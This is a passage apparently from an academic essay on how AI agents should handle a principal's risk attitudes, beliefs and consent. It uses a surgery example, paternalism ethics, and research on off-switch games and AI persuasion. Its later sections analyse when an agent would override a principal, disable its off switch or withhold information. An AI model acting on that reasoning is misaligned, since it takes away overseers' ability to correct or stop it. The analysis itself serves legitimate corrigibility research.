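Supporters of the smooth model reply that it separates beliefs from attitudes to ambiguity. The weights μ describe what the person thinks about the possible probabilities, and φ describes how she feels about not knowing which is right. We can measure φ if she can bet on which probability is right, for example on whether her heart is strong. The smooth model assumes that she treats these bets as ordinary gambles. Larry Epstein objected in 2010 that someone who dislikes unknown odds should dislike these bets too, because she doesn't know their odds either.

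The problem is easier for a designer who has an expert agent, because the agent supplies the range and the designer need not infer it from the principal's choices. The designer can ask the principal to imagine that the chance is between 0.5 and 0.8 and that nobody can narrow it down, and then ask what known chance would be just as good. If she answers 0.6, her α is two-thirds, and if she answers 0.5, she is using maxmin. Like the standard gamble, this works only if she accepts the chances she is asked to imagine.

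The agent's range can also reflect an attitude, because someone has to decide how implausible a probability must be before the agent leaves it out. If a stricter standard for exclusion widened the range to 0.4 to 0.9, alpha-maxmin with equal weights would still give 65, but maxmin would fall from 50 to 40. The designer who sets the standard therefore partly decides how cautious the system is, which is a version of Rudner's point about accepting hypotheses. If the agent reports only the bottom of its range, the principal has no say in how to treat the ambiguity.

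### Who should supply the missing part

Clatterbuck and colleagues set out three views, taken from later work by Thoma, of what attitude to risk someone should adopt when acting for another person. On the *deferential* view, the agent should adopt the other person's attitude. On the *required* view, some outside standard determines the attitude. On the *permissive* view, the agent may adopt any reasonable attitude, including their own.

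They argue that the choice depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. Suppose a cautious client learns that her adviser made a wild bet with her retirement savings and won. She has lost nothing if caution is only her strategy for getting money, but the adviser has deprived her of something if she also cares about not running such risks. They therefore distinguish *proxy agents*, which represent a user and should copy her attitude, from *off-the-shelf tools*, whose developers set the attitude and tell users what it is.

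An investment firm's menu of portfolios works like such a tool. In hypothetical figures from Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown to $389,519 by 2014 in the conservative portfolio and to $892,028 in the aggressive one. The maximum loss was 14.0% for the conservative portfolio and 44.4% for the aggressive one. The firm gives investors a real choice but offers no portfolio made up entirely of shares. A developer might also take an approach between a menu and full deference, either letting an assistant learn the user's risk attitude but refuse reckless ones, or starting it at risk neutrality and allowing limited adjustment.

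Thoma points out that the right attitude may also depend on whose decision it is. An artificial agent may act for an individual user, or for a designer or regulator who settles many similar decisions at once, and she calls the question of whom it acts for the *moral proxy problem*. In one of her cases, a rescue centre can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and Thoma finds that neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer who must set the same policy for 100 independent cases can either save 100 people for certain or save 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Choosing the certain option for all 100 cases seems unreasonable.

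The same reasoning applies to a principal with r(p) = p² if one agent makes many decisions for her. Suppose the agent faces 100 independent choices like the operation, but with smaller stakes, and her utilities add up across them. Taking the safe option every time is worth 6,000. Taking the gamble every time is worth 7,000 on average and about 6,740 by her own cautious formula, because good and bad outcomes largely offset each other. She would turn down each gamble on its own but accept all 100 together. So an assistant that places hundreds of small orders for one person serves her well by her own standard if it is risk neutral.

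Judging the 100 choices by their total utility is harder to defend when they belong to different people. If 100 patients with the same utilities each have a 0.7 chance of success, there is only about a 1% chance that operating on everyone would produce less total utility than operating on no one. But the operation would fail for about 30 of them, and the others' successes would be no use to them. Rescue cases differ because nobody knows beforehand whose life the policy will save, whereas each patient knows which operation is hers.

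Thoma's calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but an error in the agent's forecasts could affect all of them. Suppose its 0.7 is an average of two equally likely possibilities, a success rate of 0.9 for every patient and one of 0.5. Operating on 100 patients would then yield about 9,000 or about 5,000, against 6,000 from declining. However many patients there are, operating has an even chance of doing worse than declining. A designer who adopts neutrality because the decisions will average out needs to know that the agent's mistakes will average out too.

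Thoma acknowledges that both policies have drawbacks. If designers respect individual caution, the results will almost certainly be worse in total. If they impose risk neutrality, systems will make choices that their users would reject even on reflection, and companies or governments will control matters that individuals used to decide. When a designer must act for someone whose attitude is unknown, Thoma considers it attractive to adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. When a single decision affects only one identifiable patient, asking her is better than either policy.

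### How cautious language models are

Unless someone chooses a risk attitude, a language model that makes the decision applies its own. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and found the sure amount at which each model switched between the two. On this test, a risk-neutral model switches at about 9.5. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are closer to risk-neutral because they more often calculate the expected value.

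Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than most of the recent models, and its answers varied more. Its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time.

Some models changed their attitude to risk depending on who would benefit. Opus 5 switched at 9.10 when choosing for itself and 7.98 when choosing for a person, and Kimi K3 at 9.60 and 7.76. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50 in both cases, and four of the nine models made no reliable distinction. The extra caution for people may reflect an assumption that people dislike risk, which is often right. In the experiments that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56–81% of participants were averse to risk with money. But that assumption would be wrong for Nate.

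Larger stakes can also make a model more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral for gambles worth $10 on average, but gave up about 8% of the expected value when they were worth $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% at the smaller stakes and 24% at the larger. A user who tests a model with small sums may therefore find it more cautious when she trusts it with her savings.

Caution and utility are hard to separate in models as well. In one scenario, Opus 5 could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take an even chance of making 80 or only 10. It chose the 14 and explained that it did not value making decisions independently for its own sake. The choice looks like risk aversion, but the explanation is about utility. Mikaelson and colleagues say they did not try to separate the two.

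Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, separated risk attitude from belief by asking six models and 100 people to judge the danger before each decision in drone navigation, medical triage and investment tasks. Five models ranked about the same for boldness in every task. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with drones and the most cautious in the other two tasks. The models' attitudes covered a narrower range than people's, so even a choice among all six could not suit every user.

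Models may treat unknown odds very differently from known ones. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a bet with known 50/50 odds and a bet on an urn with unknown odds. Most chose the known odds nearly every time, far more consistently than people typically do. Some of the models were small, such as Qwen3-4B, so the result may not hold for the strongest systems. Still, a model that always avoids ambiguity would serve a patient badly if she minds it only a little. Here too, a program can apply her r and α to the probability or range that the model reports.

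### Several principals again

A planner who averages a couple's utilities can override a preference they share, even if the two agree about every probability and have the same attitude to risk. Suppose both use the risk function r(p) = p², and they can let a fair coin decide which of them gets a benefit worth 100 while the other gets nothing. Each values this at 0.25 × 100 = 25, so both prefer an alternative that gives each of them 26 for certain. But their average utility from the coin option is 50 however the coin lands, so the planner sees no risk in it and chooses it over the alternative.

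Harsanyi's theorem showed that people with the same probabilities can add up their utilities without such conflicts, but only if they maximise expected utility. Ambiguity aversion causes the same conflict. If the coin is bent, and both people think the chance of heads is between 0.2 and 0.8 and use maxmin, each values the coin option at 20, while the planner still values it at 50. The common-taste condition does not apply, because the couple want opposite results from the coin. The planner could instead add up each person's own risk-weighted values, comparing 25 + 25 with 26 + 26. This respects their preference but treats a certain total as if it were risky.

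Kurata and Nakamura report that Gajdos and colleagues in 2008, Mongin and Pivato in 2015, and Zuber in 2016 all found that a collective that respects unanimous preferences can hardly avoid a dictator, even when people's preferences take much more general forms than expected utility. Expected utility theory requires a preference between two options to hold when the same third option is mixed into both. Nakamura reports that Zuber replaced this requirement with a much weaker one for the collective and still found it difficult to respect everyone's preferences.

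Nakamura's own theorem lets beliefs be imprecise by degrees. Each person i has utilities and a function cᵢ that gives every probability distribution p a penalty. The penalty is 0 for the distributions she finds most plausible and grows as they become less plausible. She judges act f at least as good as act g if, for every p,

EUₚ(f) + cᵢ(p) ≥ EUₚ(g)

Suppose a patient finds a 0.7 chance of success most plausible and assigns a penalty of 15 to a 0.5 chance. At 0.5, operating is worth 50, and adding the penalty gives 65, which is more than the 60 for declining. She therefore still prefers to operate, even though the chance may be only 0.5.

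The theorem assumes that everyone's utilities are linearly independent, which here means that for each person there is a pair of outcomes that only she cares about. If the collective respects every unanimous judgement, its utilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, and its penalties satisfy

c₀(p) ≥ αᵢ cᵢ(p) for every person i and every p

where αᵢ is the weight on person i's utilities. To see why, suppose the collective gave some p a smaller penalty than this allows. Nakamura shows that we could then construct an act and a certain outcome that differ only for person i, such that she judges the act at least as good while everyone else is indifferent. The collective, taking p more seriously than she does, would not judge the act at least as good, so it would go against a judgement on which everybody agrees.

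The collective must find some distribution most plausible and give it a penalty of 0. The inequality then requires everyone with a positive weight to give that distribution a penalty of 0 too. If a wife gives a penalty of 0 only to 0.70 and her husband only to 0.71, no distribution qualifies, however small a penalty each gives the other's figure. The collective must then give one of them zero weight.

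## Whether the principal's own preference should bind a better-informed agent

Two principals whose beliefs differ by 0.01 can force a planner to ignore one of them. With a single principal, only the agent can overrule her. In the running example, she wants the operation given her own probability of 0.8, but the agent would decline it given its probability of 0.4. The agent could obey her, override her, or explain its evidence and then let her decide.

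| Design | What happens | Value by her beliefs | Value by the agent's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | She has the operation | 80 | 40 |
| Override | She doesn't have it | 60 | 60 |
| Explain, and she moves a third of the way to 0.4 | She has the operation, now giving it 0.67 | 67 | 40 |
| Explain, and she moves three-quarters of the way | She declines, now giving it 0.5 | 60 | 60 |

The explanation changes the principal's decision only if it moves her probability more than halfway from 0.8 to 0.4. By the agent's figures, explaining yields 60 if it works and 40 if it doesn't, so it is never better than overriding her. An agent that follows the combined rule would therefore explain only if it couldn't override her, or if it thought she valued being consulted or might know something it didn't.

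### The lottery ticket

She wants the operation because of her values and a forecast, and the agent accepts her values. The argument against obeying her is that if the forecast is wrong, the operation will probably get her less of what she wants, and it is hard to see why anyone should have to obey a preference based on a factual mistake.

The lottery case from the discussion of *Policy Alignment* supports the same argument. In the hard version, the agent knows the winning numbers but the principal thinks it is deluded. Demski accepts that a policy-alignment agent then won't buy the ticket. An agent that bought it anyway would not be *corrigible*, meaning willing to accept correction from people, and people have no reason to want an agent that acts on confidence they have good grounds to think unreliable. Even an agent whose beliefs happened to match the world exactly would give them no reason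 to trust it, and they might sensibly want to shut it down, though the reader who raised the case would have been happy with such an agent.

Demski is right about the choice of a design. Nobody can choose a design that guarantees the agent is always right, so a principal has to judge how often a confident agent is right. Much of the example's force also comes from its stakes. If a ticket costs $2 and the prize is $1 million, buying is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 500,000, so even a principal who thought the agent was almost certainly deluded should let it buy. The threshold for the operation is 0.6, so in that case she can reasonably base her decision on her doubts about the agent.

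### Correcting facts and correcting values

Paternalism is interfering with someone against her will for her own good. A paternalist may correct a person's means or her ends, but the combined rule corrects only means. It therefore avoids the question, raised in *Internal and External Paternalism*, of what standard a paternalist could use to judge someone's values mistaken.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism, *soft* paternalists think the state may interfere only when it needs to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and knowledgeably. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to walk across a damaged bridge, and soft paternalists would hold him back long enough to warn him. The patient has already had her warning and disagrees with it, like a man who hears about the damage and thinks the bridge will hold. On the soft paternalist view,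 the agent may override her if acting knowledgeably requires true beliefs, but not if it only requires that she has heard and understood the evidence.

Philosophers have defended both answers. Savulescu and Momeyer, in *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?*, argue that true beliefs promote autonomy, and that consent should rest on rational beliefs as well as on information. They ask doctors to help patients think more rationally, which favours explaining things to patients over overriding their choices. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, objects that a strict ban on paternalism would sometimes require us to let people harm themselves unintentionally. *The Duty Against Paternalism* rejects the common view that defective choices need no protection, arguing that even a less than rational creature's freedom is worth protecting and that interfering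 with it requires consent.

Medicine has largely settled the matter in practice. During the 20th century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (2011), an ethos that put patients in charge of their own care replaced one founded on trust in doctors' decisions. Groll (2011), in *What Health Care Providers Know*, discusses a competent patient, Mr. Johnson, who will probably die of gangrene unless a surgeon amputates his little toe. He refuses, and Groll imagines three possible reasons:

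- He thinks that amputation won't save him and that he will recover without it.
- He thinks God will cure him.
- He agrees with his doctor about the odds, but would rather die with ten toes than live with nine.

Medical evidence could show that Mr. Johnson has the odds wrong, but not that he should care less about his toes. The combined rule reflects this difference, since it would recommend amputation if he were wrong about the odds but not if he preferred to die intact. His doctor, however, may not amputate in any of the three cases. Groll thinks doctors can often claim to know what is best for a patient, and may try to persuade him, but a competent patient has the right to make a bad decision. A doctor's knowledge gives her authority over what she tells him, but she still needs his consent to act.

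The religious case is awkward for the combined rule. Groll notes that the claim that God generally cures gangrene can be tested by counting recoveries. But the claim that God will cure Mr. Johnson in particular can't be tested in any way that could help him decide. An agent that used its own probabilities would treat both claims as errors and amputate. Groll also warns that disagreements about ends can look like disagreements about means. A woman who wants her healthy leg removed and the surgeon who refuses may both say they want her to be as healthy as possible, but mean different things by "healthy". So an agent allowed to override only beliefs will sometimes override a value by mistake.

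### What a proof of reliability would change

Suppose somebody proves to the principal that the agent is calibrated, so that 40 of every 100 operations it rates at 0.4 succeed. One reason for obeying her was that she couldn't tell the agent's expertise from error or manipulation, and the proof largely removes that reason. But if she accepts the proof and knows nothing the agent doesn't, she will adopt the 0.4 and decline the operation herself, so the agent will have nothing to override.

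The principal may know something the agent doesn't, even if the agent is calibrated. Suppose the agent gives 100 patients a 0.4 chance of a successful operation. Twenty of them have recovered well from similar operations that are missing from its records, and their real chance is 0.8. The other 80 have a chance of 0.3. The agent is calibrated, since 16 + 24 = 40 operations would succeed. If it overrides everyone and refuses to operate, each patient gets a utility of 60. If only the 20 have the operation, the average is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64. Patients without special knowledge who insist on the operation lose 30 each, so letting patients decide is better than overriding them only if fewer than one in six of the 80 insist. The value of a human check therefore depends on how well people's objections reflect what they know. Only a proof that the agent's forecast already includes everything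 the principal knows would remove this reason for a check.

The agent may also be wrong about the principal's utilities, which a proof about its forecasts can't rule out. If declining is worth 30 to her instead of 60, she should have the operation even at 0.4. Before she sees the proof, her insistence on operating is poor evidence of such an error, because at 0.8 she would insist in either case. Once she has accepted the 0.4, insisting makes sense only if declining is worth less than 40 to her. If she still objects after the agent has convinced her about the odds, the agent should therefore take her objection as a sign that it has her utilities wrong.

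At least one version of the argument from autonomy survives too. Santa Clara University's *For Your Own Good* describes two. Mill thought that people should choose for themselves partly because each person knows her own feelings and circumstances best. The patient still knows her feelings best, but the proof shows that the agent knows her odds better. Followers of Immanuel Kant object that paternalism violates a person's dignity, and that objection doesn't depend on who knows more. In LSE's *Identity Threat*, Ursula may concede that Tina is the better judge of where Ursula should study without conceding that Tina is entitled to guide her choice. Likewise, proving that the agent forecasts better doesn't settle who should decide.

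The argument for overriding the principal is weak when the agent could convince her. Until she has evidence that the agent is reliable, she has no good reason to regard her belief as a mistake, and once she has that evidence she will usually agree with the agent. The argument matters mainly when she cannot hear the evidence, for example under anaesthetic, or hears it and won't apply it to herself. She can also authorise the agent in advance to act on its own probabilities, and she will want to if she expects its reports to be good. Acting on that authority is hardly paternalism. She would be wise to keep the power to withdraw it, since a withdrawal may be the only sign that the agent has her values wrong.

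### Whether the agent would let her stop it

That power is worth something only if the agent leaves it alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a robot that aims to serve a person would do so. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, she either allows the act or switches the robot off. Let U be what the act is worth to her, compared with 0 for switching off. She knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. If she chooses rationally, waiting is better than the best of the robot's other options by

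Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. The earlier agent thought the patient equally likely to value declining at 60 or at 30, so operating is worth either 20 less than declining or 10 more. Since each case has probability one half, Δ is the smaller of 10 and 5, which is also what the agent could gain by asking about her values.

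Waiting is useful because the robot can learn about U from her decision. An agent that is already certain of her utilities and its own probabilities has nothing to learn from her, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot does best to wait only if she is sure to choose as it would. In the running example, the agent thinks declining is worth 20 more than operating and knows she would use the switch to stop it from declining. By its own figures it loses 20 by letting her, so it has a reason to disable the switch. Demski points out that a value-learning agent can always resist people in this way if it is confident enough. A policy-alignment agent can think its plan is good and still think people would want it to accept correction on principle. Demski concedes that it might not think people want this, and suggests a bias that would require a lot of evidence before it concluded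 that people didn't want to be able to correct it.

Human error also weakens the incentive to wait. Suppose the patient shares the agent's beliefs but makes the wrong choice with probability e. In the example where she may value declining at 60 or 30, waiting is worth 5 − 15e more than declining without asking, so the agent should ask only if e is below a third. If the agent were 95% sure that operating was better, it should ask only if e were below about 10%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

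Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an act worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot would expect to lose |μ| P(C) if she overruled it at random. It has reason to wait only if its uncertainty, multiplied by how strongly her choices respond to the act's value, exceeds that loss.

A designer might try to make a robot more obedient by making it doubt its estimates more than the evidence warrants. In simulations, this strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) used working machine-learning models to have the robot learn a person's utility from her stated preferences. They too found that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is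 uncertain about her utility.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot does, which is the opposite of the situation of an expert agent. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, gave each side its own information. In their example, a woman wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, which only she can see, and her assistant has either legacy or modern code for the job, which only the assistant can see. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

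| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for the human's approval, she should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an expected payoff of 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and wait only with modern code, which yields 7/4. An assistant with exactly her goals therefore sometimes acts without her approval even though she is perfectly rational, and she would endorse the plan beforehand.

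Garber and colleagues prove that if either side's information adds nothing to the other's, the better-informed side can make every decision at no loss. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the principal more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait for her decision, and the payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run one type of code without asking, and the payoff is 4/3. She can then infer from its waiting which type of code it has, and she knows enough to use that information.

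Communication can have a similar effect. Adding a single message to those the assistant can send may change its best plan from always waiting to almost never waiting. But if the assistant can tell the principal everything it has seen, it can leave every decision to her. In the file example, an honest one-word message about the type of code would let her run it only when it worked, for a payoff of 2.

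These results assume that the game has one round, that asking carries no penalty and that both sides start from the same prior, so they apply to a patient who hasn't seen her scan but not to one who reads the same scan differently. Garber and colleagues leave open how often cases like theirs arise in practice. They also show that if the human infers nothing from the assistant's decision to wait, giving her more information can leave her worse off, so an assistant could have a reason to withhold information from her.

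### Explaining to someone who can be persuaded

Explanation solves the file problem because the woman can rely on what the assistant tells her. But a patient listening to an expert agent may not be able to judge its arguments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. AI systems moved people's agreement with political positions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. Champion debaters moved it by about 8 points, and by about 10 after practising against the AI that had beaten them. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence, and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

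The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded about equally well. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt their partner had lied.

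Hackenburg and colleagues measured political attitudes and donations, so their figures don't measure shifts in a patient's estimate of her odds. But they are directly relevant to the human check. Among the 100 patients to whom the agent gave 0.4, letting patients decide gave an average of 64 if only the 20 with special knowledge had the operation. Suppose the agent talks 90% of the patients out of it, including 90% of those 20. The average is then 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58, which is worse than the 60 from overriding everyone. If an agent persuades people equally well whether or not they have good reason to disagree, their consent adds no information.

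The AI's effect on attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. By then, a patient whom an agent had talked into an operation would already have had it.

This is a reason to change how the agent explains. It could ask what she knows before it argues, then give its probability, its record on similar cases and the few findings that matter most. In the experiment, limiting the AI to shorter and slower messages made it less persuasive. A hospital could also check whether patients with good reasons to disagree keep their view more often than patients without such reasons.

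A patient may also accept advice for reasons different from the agent's. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. 40% of the time, people chose the adviser that reasoned from their own values but recommended the opposite option. 31% of the time, they chose the one that reasoned from their values and recommended the option those values favoured, and 29% of the time, the one that recommended that option for reasons drawn from a competing value. The researchers recorded which adviser people would ask, not whether they followed its advice. Still, people evidently don't need to share an adviser's reasons to want its advice. So if the patient agrees to decline, the agent shouldn't conclude that it has her values right. She may dread that particular hospital and want the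 same operation somewhere else.

For new, hypothetical tasks, people rejected all three advisers 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act for them. Many people who are glad to have an agent's opinion do not want it to carry out the decision.

### Asking only where it matters

An agent that makes hundreds of small choices for someone can't explain each one. It needs to ask her only when her threshold, the probability at which she would switch choices, lies between its probability and its estimate of hers. In the earlier hospital example, it would ask about 40% of the patients. Since the agent may have her probability or her utilities slightly wrong, it should also ask when the threshold lies just outside that range. If she knows the rule, she can infer from being asked that the agent probably disagrees with her.

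Some disagreements are too lopsided to need much discussion. If declining is worth 42 to her, the agent expects operating to lose only 2, while she expects declining to lose 38, so the agent can state its estimate and do as she wishes. An explanation is most worth her time if declining is worth 78, because the agent then expects operating to lose 38, while she expects declining to lose only 2.

A further rule is that the agent should ask before doing anything that can't be undone. If it changes her exercise programme on its own judgement, it can change it back when she objects, but nobody can reverse an operation. Keeping the choice open can also settle the disagreement. Suppose a month's delay would lower her utility by 5 and allow a test that showed whether the operation would succeed. By her beliefs, waiting is worth 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 55 = 87, against 80 for operating now. By the agent's,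 it is worth 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 55 = 71, against 60 for declining. Both would wait as long as the delay lowered her utility by less than 12, and so would anyone whose probability lay between theirs, so they can agree to wait without deciding whose probability is right.

Refusing to act can also be irreversible. Mr. Johnson has gangrene and cannot wait a month for a test, so an agent advising him would have to make its case now and accept his answer.
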